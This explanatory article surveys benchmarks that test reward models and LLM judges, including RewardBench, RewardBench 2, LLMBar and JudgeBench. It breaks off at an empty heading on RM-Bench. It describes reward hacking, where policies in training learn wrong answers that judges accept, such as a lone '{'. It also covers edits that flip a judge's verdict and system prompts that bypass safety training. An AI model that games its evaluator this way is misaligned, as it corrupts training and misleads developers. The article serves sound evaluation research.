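# Benchmarks of how well LLM judges and reward models withstand adversarial answers

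## What is tested when a reward model or an AI judge is benchmarked?

Developers of large language models (LLMs) need to tell good answers from bad ones, both to compare their models and to train them. A short program can often check a sum or a piece of code, but no such program exists for a summary or advice, and people read too slowly to score every answer. One small training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) produced 76,800 answers. Developers therefore hand much of the scoring to other AI systems, mainly reward models, LLM judges and verifiers.

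Reward models and AI judges make mistakes, which carry over into whatever depends on their scores. A benchmark measures how often these evaluators correctly judge a set of answers whose quality is already known. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) calls this meta-evaluation. The first widely used suite for reward models, RewardBench, dates from 2024, and many others have followed. The answers in these suites are fixed, whereas a model in training keeps changing its answers in whatever way raises its score. The main question about these benchmarks is how well a good result on fixed answers predicts an evaluator's accuracy on answers that change in this way.

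### Reward models, LLM judges and verifiers

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually build one by adding a small final layer that produces the score to a language model, then training it on preference pairs (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, which people or another model have labelled as better ("chosen") and worse ("rejected").

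The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and puts the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, written $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short.

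Suppose a reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model gives the first answer an 82% probability of being preferred. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which here is 0.20 if the higher-scoring answer is the chosen one and 1.70 if it is the rejected one. A score of 2.0 therefore means little by itself, because training constrains it only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

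An LLM judge is a language model that reads instructions along with the material to assess, and usually gives its verdict as text. It may grade one answer, choose between two, or rank a longer list, and it often adds an explanation. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The prompt tells the judge to compare two assistants' answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and so on, and to finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also tells the judge not to favour an answer because of its position, its length or the name of the assistant. Position bias, at least, is a documented failing of LLM judges.

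A verifier is a program or language model that decides whether an answer is correct. The verifiers that Lyu and colleagues study are language models that check whether the answer from the policy (the language model being trained) matches a reference answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by Wang (2026), the judge gets a maths problem and a proposed solution but no reference, and must answer Yes or No on whether the final answer is correct. Its score is the difference between the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No", rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The task is much harder without a reference, because a judge that can't solve the problem itself can only go by how plausible the solution looks.

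The labels "reward model" and "LLM judge" overlap. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes generative reward models, which write a critique before reaching a verdict. These could also be called LLM judges. For a benchmark, the form of the output is mostly what matters, whether it is a number for each answer, a choice among several answers, or a yes or no.

### What developers do with the scores

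A judge's errors do the least harm when it is used only to rank systems, because they can misplace a system in the ranking but don't change the system itself. For example, AlpacaFarm, an early evaluation of chatbots, has a language model compare each of a system's answers with the answer of a fixed reference system, and reports how often the system wins.

In best-of-N sampling the scores decide which answer the user sees. The language model produces N answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

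$$j^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r_j.$$

The model's weights don't change, which limits the damage a bad scoring rule can do. If a model produces a particular faulty answer once in a thousand attempts, that answer appears in only about 1.6% of batches of 16.

Reinforcement learning removes this limit. The policy produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps, so an answer that was rare at the start can become common if it scores highly.

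Most early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the policy's reward. An answer's advantage is its actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also clips the update, so once an answer's probability has moved in the desired direction past a set ratio to its earlier value, moving it further in that step doesn't improve the training objective.

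Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues use groups of eight, with a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. If it accepts only one, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six gets about 0.5. A single accepted answer to a difficult prompt therefore gets nearly five times the advantage of an accepted answer to an easy one, whether or not the verifier was right to accept it.

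Either algorithm can include a KL term, which penalizes the policy according to how far its probability distribution is from the starting model's. Lyu and colleagues leave this term out, as does Wang, so their policies could drift any distance from the starting model to get higher scores from the judge.

### Accuracy, chance levels and false positives

For reward models the standard measure is pairwise accuracy. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced RewardBench, give the reward model a prompt with the chosen answer, then the same prompt with the rejected answer, and count a win if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write this as an expectation over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of answer pairs for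 a prompt $x$:

$$\text{acc} = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward model, $r_G$ is the true quality, and the bracket is 1 when the two agree on the order and 0 otherwise. A reward model's accuracy depends on $\mathcal{D}$, the collection of prompts and answers used to measure it. "Static accuracy" means accuracy on a fixed test set.

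When a benchmark item has one right and one wrong answer, random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, sets one right answer against three wrong ones on most of its items, and the right one must outscore all three. Random guessing then scores 25%, because each of the four answers is equally likely to come out on top. Percentages from suites with different formats are therefore not directly comparable, and a score of 60% is modest on pairs but considerably better among four.

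Verifiers label single answers, so they need other measures. Accuracy can be misleading. On a test set with 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but useless. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 100%. For training, this rate is arguably more important than accuracy, because each false positive rewards a wrong answer.

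If a judge outputs a graded score, its false-positive rate depends on the threshold for accepting an answer. Wang sets each judge's threshold so that it accepts 80% of correct answers. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter judge built on Qwen2.5 accepted 16% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the judge accepted 45%. The rate also depends on which wrong answers are tested. Lyu and colleagues measured it for individual strings on 471 maths problems and found that, for the same judge, one string's rate could differ by as much as 67 percentage points from the average for its family of similar strings.

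The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a cutoff score. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Wang's two judges had AUCs of 0.885 and 0.740. AUC is like pairwise accuracy, except that the two answers in a pair may belong to different questions.

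### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Pairwise accuracy and AUC both depend only on the order of the scores. To see how much this leaves out, suppose two reward models, X and Y, score four answers to one maths problem.

| Answer | True rank | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: correct but muddled | 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| C: wrong | 3 | 0.0 | −6.0 |
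| D: the words "Thought process:" and nothing else | 4 | −1.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose the benchmark contains A, B and C. Both models order all three pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, X's scores imply a 73% preference for A over B, while Y's imply only 52%. In a GRPO group of these three answers, X would give them advantages of 1, 0 and −1. Y would give about 0.59, 0.57 and −1.15, which would push the policy towards B, the muddled answer, almost as strongly as towards A, the clear one.

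Ranking measures depend only on the order of the scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes in a proof that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the pairwise error unchanged. Stretching or compressing the gaps between scores therefore has no effect on the benchmark result as long as the order stays the same. RewardBench 2 addresses part of this problem with a subset called Ties, made up of questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The subset's score takes into account whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

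Y ranks D, the worst answer, first, and a test without D cannot reveal this. With D included, Y gets three of six pairs right, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while X stays at 100%. Best-of-N with Y would return D every time D appeared in the sample. How often that happens depends on the policy, which the benchmark contains no information about. Razin and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores only the current policy's own answers to the training prompts. If those answers differ substantially from the benchmark's, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

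### Where misleading answers come from

A bad answer that gets a good score may have one of three origins, and what the evidence shows about evaluators depends heavily on which one it is.

Hard negatives are wrong answers written or selected for a test set because they look as good as the right one. RewardBench's hard negatives include buggy code and fluent replies to a slightly different request from the one in the prompt. One problem in RewardBench 2 gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80°, and the three wrong answers work through the definitions methodically before calling the triangle obtuse. Hard negatives are set before testing, and every evaluator judges the same ones.

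To make an altered answer, an attacker or tester takes an existing answer, usually a bad one, and edits it to change the judge's verdict without improving the answer. One such edit adds an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. In the extreme case, nothing of the original answer remains. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM verifiers can mark a lone "{" as a correct solution to a maths problem. These tests target how the judge reads the text, so an altered answer need not be something a language model would write unprompted.

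The remaining kind arises during training, without a human author. A policy produces a wrong answer by chance, the evaluator accepts it, and the algorithm makes similar answers more likely. The policy can thus learn to exploit the evaluator by producing bad answers that it accepts. Wang gives an example from step 57 of a GRPO run. The problem was to find how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly worked out the three counts as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

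That solution would fit in a set of hard negatives, and a policy can also arrive at "{" by itself. Of the 14 families of strings that Lyu and colleagues test, 13 come from an earlier study of verifiers under attack and in reinforcement learning. Test authors and policies differ in how they select answers. A test author chooses a limited number of examples without regard to the particular judge, while a policy tries tens of thousands of answers against one judge and keeps what works. This can lead to overoptimization, where the judge's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Detecting it requires a gold label, a trusted verdict on each answer that plays no part in the reward. Wang compares the final number with the known solution. Lyu and colleagues use a rule-based checker, which agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 answers. Both studies chose mathematics, where such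 checks are easy. Gold labels are much harder to get for summaries and advice, the kinds of answers that make evaluators necessary.

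## How do RewardBench and RewardBench 2 construct misleading wrong answers?

RewardBench took most of its difficult chat items from an older test, LLMBar. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu et al., 2023) introduced LLMBar to check whether LLM judges notice when a well-written answer fails to do what the user asked. Each of its 419 items has an instruction, two answers and a label for the better one.

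Earlier test sets were poorly suited to this because many of their labels reflected little more than taste. Human annotators agreed on only 63% of the pairs in MT-Bench and 66% of those in AlpacaFarm, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one AlpacaFarm item, the task is to write any question with a yes-or-no answer. One answer is a question about whether you had lunch today, and the other is about whether you attended the meeting. The lunch question is labeled as better, but a judge can't be right or wrong about that choice. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better than the other. On a sample of 80 items, two team members who had not built the items agreed 94% of the time.

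One hundred of the items, the Natural set, are heavily edited examples from existing preference data. The other 319 form the Adversarial set, where the wrong answer usually looks better than the right one.

### Good answers to the wrong question

Neighbor, the largest adversarial subset with 134 items, gets its wrong answers by swapping the question. For an instruction $I$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, a search finds the most similar other instruction whose similarity still falls below a limit $\epsilon$:

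$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \text{sim}(I,I'')<\epsilon} \text{sim}(I,I'').$$

The similarity is the cosine between the two instructions' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. Without the limit, the search would return paraphrases, and a good answer to $I'$ would also be a good answer to $I$. A weak model, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, then writes the right answer by responding to $I$. The wrong answer is the dataset's own answer to $I'$. A stronger model or a person wrote it, so it tends to be more polished than the right answer.

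For example, one instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The weak model answered 144, which Zeng and colleagues corrected by hand to 96 (six faces of 4 × 4). The search found a neighbour about how to calculate the surface area of a cube. In the finished item, the correct answer is just the number 96, and the wrong answer is two sentences that describe the method and end with the formula $6s^2$. The formula is correct and the explanation looks more helpful than a lone number, but it never gives the area.

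In GPTInst (92 items), GPT-4 alters the instruction, and ChatGPT's answer to the altered version serves as the wrong answer. For example, one user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong answer accurately explains "bigger fish to fry". Zeng and colleagues also tried using ChatGPT to alter the instructions, but it failed almost every time. GPT-4 mostly replaces one phrase with a related one, so the subset is less varied than Neighbor.

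For GPTOut (47 items), GPT-4 receives only the original instruction and is told to write a response that looks correct but doesn't help. This was hard even for GPT-4, and most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad. When asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. One of the items kept is a request for a nickname. The wrong answer offers "Nickname", and the right one asks for an interesting fact about the user.

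Zeng and colleagues wrote the last 46 items, the Manual subset, themselves. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer, that there was an independence referendum, takes a single sentence. The wrong answer is a long paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and the separatist movement, with no mention of the vote.

Four ChatGPT-based judges then compared the two answers in each candidate pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. Zeng and colleagues discarded any pair for which a majority of the verdicts were correct, and checked and edited the rest by hand.

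ChatGPT's own results are not very informative, because this filter removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT found easy. With a plain prompt, it chose correctly in 32% of adversarial pairs (averaged over the four subsets) and in 18% of Neighbor pairs. Results from models that took no part in the filtering are more informative. Two reward models from AlpacaFarm scored 31% and 38% on the Adversarial set, against 68% and 70% on the Natural set. Their adversarial scores were well below chance, so they must have preferred the polished answers. GPT-4 scored 73% with the plain prompt and 83% with the best one, while the human annotators agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs in their sample.

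Most of GPT-4's improvement came from giving it a few rules, which raised its score from 73% to 81%. The main ones were to check first whether an answer carries out the instruction and to mark down anything more or less than it asks for. When GPT-4 also had to explain its reasoning before the verdict, the score fell to 77%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was often even more biased towards the better-looking answer.

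### What RewardBench added

RewardBench has a section called Chat Hard, which contains all of LLMBar and 37 pairs from MT-Bench in which one answer was rated 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. Of the 456 items in Chat Hard, 70% are adversarial.

The other sections use different kinds of wrong answers. Most of the 358 items in Chat pair a strong model's answer with a weaker model's, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with that of Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Of the 1,431 items in Reasoning, 984 pair a correct program with a buggy version that often differs by only one or two tokens. These cover 164 tasks in each of six programming languages. The other 447 are maths problems, each with a human reference solution and a wrong solution from a language model.

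RewardBench's Safety category has 740 items. In 490 of them, the right answer refuses a harmful request and the wrong one complies. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but contains words that might trigger a refusal, and the refusal is the wrong answer. Including both kinds exposes reward models that favor or penalize refusals regardless of the prompt. On XSTest, the dataset behind many of these prompts, the chat model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the refusal higher for 81% of the prompts that should be refused, but scored the helpful reply higher for only 42% of the harmless ones. The reward model UltraRM-13b leaned toward compliance, with 66% and 95% respectively.

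A section's score is the share of its items that the evaluator ranks correctly, except that maths and code count equally within Reasoning. A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages results on older preference test sets. It gets half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. The overall score is

$$\frac{\text{Chat}+\text{Chat Hard}+\text{Safety}+\text{Reasoning}+0.5\times\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

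ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3, had the highest overall score in the June 2024 results. It scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets, for an overall score of 89.0. Going by its subset scores, it got 225 of the 319 adversarial pairs right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored higher on Chat Hard (80.6) but came second overall (88.1).

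Under this formula, Chat Hard makes up 22% of the overall score, and its adversarial pairs make up only about 16% of the overall score. An evaluator can therefore rank high despite a serious bias toward polished answers. Starling-RM-34B, for example, ranked fifth among the open models with an overall score of 81.4, yet it scored below chance on three of the four adversarial subsets. In Neighbor pairs, where the wrong answer is a good answer to a different question, it chose correctly only 31% of the time.

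### Criticisms of the first version

The HelpSteer3 paper, which describes a set of human preference labels from Nvidia, criticises RewardBench because the leading models had scored close to 95%, right and wrong answers often come from different models with different styles, and GPT-4's labels favour models trained on GPT-4 data. The published results allow a rough check of each complaint.

Parts of RewardBench were nearly saturated in the first published results. One reward model scored 99.4 on Chat, and GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct program over the buggy one 96% to 99% of the time in all six languages. At scores this high, the ranking depends on very few items, since one percentage point on Chat is fewer than four items.

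The complaint about style seems justified for the maths items, where people wrote the right solutions and language models wrote the wrong ones. An OpenAssistant reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters got 95% of these items right, while GPT-4 Turbo got 67% and Claude 3 Opus 61%. The small model is unlikely to have been better at checking mathematics. Another reward model, Beaver-7B, got 9%. A model that could not tell the solutions apart would get about 50%, so Beaver-7B must have picked up some consistent difference between the human and model solutions and scored the wrong solutions higher because of it. Lambert and colleagues themselves warned that the formats in the reasoning section might contain such spurious cues.

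Comparing Chat with Neighbor shows a similar pattern. The right answer usually comes from the stronger model in Chat and from the weaker one in Neighbor. Starling-RM-34B scored 97% on Chat and 31% on Neighbor, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 57% and 84%. A fixed preference for or against the stronger models' style would produce these results, so some of what looks like skill at spotting misleading answers may be a bias against polished answers. The scores can't show whether this is so, because the two subsets also differ in their prompts.

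The objection about GPT-4 affects fewer items. GPT-4's ratings determine which answer is better only in the MT-Bench pairs, which make up 105 of the 2,985 items outside Prior Sets. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the right answers to another 100. In GPTOut, GPT-4 instead wrote the wrong answers, and Zeng and colleagues cautioned that it might have an unfair advantage in judging them. Any such advantage did not make the subset easy, since GPT-4 scored 72% on it with the best prompt, lower than on any of the other three adversarial subsets.

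Reuse is arguably a more serious problem. RewardBench draws on public prompts and answers, so developers can train on them by accident or tune their models to raise the score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 across 17 reward models they had trained themselves. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models, which could mean that some of those developers had optimised for the first version.

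### How RewardBench 2 makes and checks its wrong answers

RewardBench 2 mostly uses previously unpublished prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions people asked chatbots through WildChat, which collected conversations with users' consent. Malik and colleagues started from about 3,000 candidates and confirmed that the prompts did not overlap with 20 widely used evaluations of language models. Avoiding overlap matters because their later experiments test whether benchmark scores predict performance on such evaluations.

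Most of the answers come from 20 different models, and people wrote a few, to guard against favouritism. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model (the language model they were built on) higher than other reward models do. If one model had written all the right answers, reward models built on it could have had an advantage.

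In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The largest of these, Focus (495 prompts), uses LLMBar's method. A language model rewrites the user's prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts become the wrong answers to the original. For example, one user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers cover the bombings' effects on international relations, their environmental impact and the shift in American public opinion. Unlike in LLMBar, a wrong answer did not have to mislead a judge before it could enter the set. Malik and colleagues also checked the method as a whole rather than each item.

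Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether an evaluator notices false statements. Some wrong answers contain errors that models made unprompted. Others come from models instructed to insert subtle mistakes, like the answer on cricket that invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers to each prompt, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

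Reward models had more trouble when all the wrong answers came from models that were trying to be accurate than when they contained planted mistakes. So an answer designed to mislead is not necessarily the most misleading one. This matters for training, because nearly all of the policy's wrong answers will be unintentional at first.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the AI judges used to label answers, and it picked the right answer on every item that survived the filter. Yet it scores only 73% on Factuality when tested on the benchmark as an ordinary judge. The most likely explanation is that it had to pick the most accurate answer during filtering but has to pick the best answer on the benchmark.

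The 160 Precise Instruction Following prompts are user questions with an added constraint, such as answering without the letter u. Small programs check that one answer meets the constraint and three don't. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The wrong answers explain the Greek origin well but leave out most of the emojis.

In this domain, it can be unclear whether a poor answer that meets the constraint should beat an excellent one that breaks it. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that they would be of similar quality. This also prevents differences in style between models from giving the right answer away. They also dropped constraints that ruin the text, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

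The wrong answers in Math (183 prompts) are ordinary failed attempts. Several models strong in mathematics each produced five solutions, and the majority answer served as a provisional reference. A small Llama model then compared every solution with it. Even the best models are unreliable at this kind of checking, so Malik and colleagues verified every item by hand.

The Safety category of RewardBench 2 (450 prompts) sets one answer that declines a request, at least in part, against three that comply. Recent models almost always declined when they should, so Malik and colleagues got wrong answers by using older or deliberately unguarded models, and system prompts that bypass a model's safety training. GPT-4o graded the answers against written rubrics, and people then checked all of them. The benchmark leaves out categories on which reasonable people disagree, such as requests for opinions.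 One weakness of the design is that a reward model that favors refusals indiscriminately would score very well, because the right answer is always the one that declines. The 250 harmless prompts in the first RewardBench would have exposed this bias.

### The Ties score, step by step

Each of the 102 prompts in Ties has several right answers. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts with some help from AI models. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose two reward models, V and W, score three right answers and one wrong answer as follows.

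| Answer | Score from V | Score from W |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Green | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Violet | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.9 | 0.5 |

To pass the accuracy part of the score, a model must rate every right answer above every wrong one. This holds if its lowest-scoring right answer scores above its highest-scoring wrong one. Those scores are 2.2 and 1.9 for V, and 2.8 and 0.5 for W, so both models pass.

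In the other part, a model passes if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread between its highest and lowest scores for right answers. W passes, with a gap of 2.3 and a spread of 0.2, while V fails, with a gap of 0.3 and a spread of 0.8. The subset's score is a weighted combination of the two parts.

V scores red higher than violet, and this matters in training. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, V's scores would give red an advantage of 1.20, green 0.37, violet −0.47 and brown −1.10. The algorithm would make violet less likely although it is correct, and over many steps the policy would learn to output "red" every time. With W's scores, the three correct answers would get advantages of 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42, and brown would get −1.50.

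### The first results

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. For LLM judges, Malik and colleagues tried two procedures and reported the better result. In one, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. In the other, it rates each answer from 1 to 10 and gets partial credit if the right answer shares the top rating. Judges often give several answers the same rating.

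Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest overall score in 2025, at 84.1. The medians below are for the 21 leading evaluators that Malik and colleagues list.

| Domain | Prompts | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 66.3 | 45.0 |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | 70.5 |
| Factuality | 475 | 87.2 | 76.2 |
| Ties | 102 | 90.6 | 81.1 |
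| Safety | 450 | 96.9 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 94.2 |

Evaluators score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, which Malik and colleagues take as a sign of a much harder test. I wouldn't read the drop as a measure of how much more misleading the new answers are, because a good part of it probably comes from having to rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If an evaluator ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the right answer above all three $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time. That is a drop of 17 points even though no single wrong answer is harder. The true effect is smaller, because a weak right answer tends to lose to several wrong ones at once. Still, one of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained fell from 88.9 to 72.6, close to the 70 expected if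 its mistakes were independent.

Evaluators score by far the lowest on Precise Instruction Following. Fifteen of the 21 score 50 or less, even though a few lines of code can check whether an answer meets the constraint. The four answers are otherwise about equally good, so an evaluator has to check the constraint itself and can't rely on general quality. In Math, the two Gemini 2.5 models score 89.8 and 85.2 as LLM judges, while the best reward model reaches 77.6. A judge can work through the problem before giving its verdict, which probably explains much of the difference.

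The reverse is true on Focus, where Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest score of the 21, at 80.5, and a Skywork reward model with only 4 billion parameters scores 96.6. Training data seems to matter a great deal. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base on two preference collections. The one trained on the Tulu collection scored 71.3 on Focus, and the one trained on Skywork's scored 93.7. On Factuality, the Tulu-trained model did better, scoring 74.3 to the other's 62.9. A high Focus score may therefore mainly reflect training on this kind of trick.

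Only some of these wrong answers are adversarial, meaning that someone designed them to deceive. In the first RewardBench, these are the wrong answers in the 319 LLMBar pairs. The bugs in the code items are also deliberate, but they test close reading and don't make the program look better than the correct one. In RewardBench 2, the adversarial answers are those in Focus and those with planted errors in Factuality. The wrong answers in Math, the unprompted errors in Factuality and the broken constraints in Precise Instruction Following are difficult but not designed to deceive, and the wrong answers in Safety are fairly obvious. The two domains with the lowest median scores contain no deliberate deception, while Focus, the most clearly adversarial domain, has the highest median score.

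LLMBar is the only one of these sets that kept wrong answers because judges had preferred them to the correct ones. Those judges all ran on ChatGPT as it was in 2023, so even these answers were selected for one model's errors, and a newer evaluator may make quite different ones.

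## How do JudgeBench, RM-Bench and newer suites test correctness when both answers look good?

A reward model could score well on RewardBench's maths items just by telling human-written solutions from machine-written ones. Two suites from October 2024 largely remove this clue by taking both answers from the same model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests LLM judges on hard questions with known solutions. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models and also rewrites each answer in three styles to measure how much style affects the score.

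### JudgeBench: right and wrong answers from one model

Tan and colleagues judge answers first by whether they address the question, then by whether they are correct, and consider style only between answers that meet both conditions. For the question "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. Human preferences are a poor guide to correctness on hard problems, because annotators short of time may pick the longer or more plausible answer. JudgeBench therefore takes its labels from known solutions.

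To build the pairs, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked every answer against the solution. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and for the rest they paired a right answer with a wrong one. They reasoned that if a model solves a problem only some of the time, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Style is little help in picking the right answer because the same model wrote both, and length doesn't help because right answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561.

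JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in four domains. The largest, Knowledge (154 pairs), uses college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 of 1,400 sampled questions, and Tan and colleagues kept 11 from each of 14 subjects. Reasoning (98 pairs) and Mathematics (56) draw on LiveBench, which releases new questions every month so that models are less likely to have trained on them. Coding (42) uses contest problems.

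Automatic checking can mark a correct answer wrong because of a typo. One question about a jaw muscle asked for the letter of the chosen option to be written five times. GPT-4o chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", so the checking program marked the answer wrong. A judge could pick out such an answer by its typo without knowing the anatomy. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the answers with the solutions, and they discarded any answer on which GPT-4o-mini and the program disagreed.

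### How the order rule changes the scores

JudgeBench gives each judge every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because LLM judges are prone to position bias. A judge gets credit for a pair if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts or two ties count as an error.

Tan and colleagues compare all scores with a chance level of 50%. This is correct for reward models, whose scores don't depend on the order of the answers, but too high for a judge that guesses at random each time, because its two guesses are both right on only 25% of pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%. Mistral-7B-Instruct came close to this with a plain prompt, choosing the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scoring 7%.

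The best-known launch result was GPT-4o's score of 51% with a plain prompt, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. This is a little harsh, because the score counts contradictory verdicts as errors even though one verdict in each contradictory pair is correct. GPT-4o's average accuracy across the two orders could be anywhere from 51%, if it never contradicted itself, to about 75%, if all its errors were contradictions.

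The rule also distorts the comparison between judges and reward models. Skywork trained both a judge and a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge scored 53.4% against the reward model's 62.3%. But the judge contradicted itself on 18.9% of the pairs, and giving half credit for these raises its score to 62.9%, about the same as the reward model's. So its lower score came from sensitivity to answer order, not from being worse at identifying correct answers. That sensitivity is still a defect in a judge that will see each pair only once.

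The other launch scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o scored 57% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. The five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and four of them got exactly half of the coding pairs right. With 350 pairs, the margin of error for a score near 60% is about 5 points either way, so these results don't show which of the five was best. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75%, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 81% and got all 42 coding pairs right.

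That jump fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a model judges these pairs about as well as it solves the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% of the problems and judged 64% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 55% and judged 57% correctly. The match is looser within domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of the coding problems but judged only 26% of the coding pairs correctly, while in mathematics it solved 38% and judged 64% correctly. Overall, JudgeBench still seems to measure problem-solving more than any separate judging skill, so scores should rise as models get better at maths and code.

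Taking all the answers from GPT-4o has a drawback, because the pairs come from questions on which GPT-4o is unreliable. Tan and colleagues tested the effect by building another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 54% on Claude's pairs. The ranking of these two judges therefore depends on which of them wrote the answers. This matters for training when the policy and the judge come from the same base model, since they may well make errors on the same problems.

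### RM-Bench: small errors in three styles

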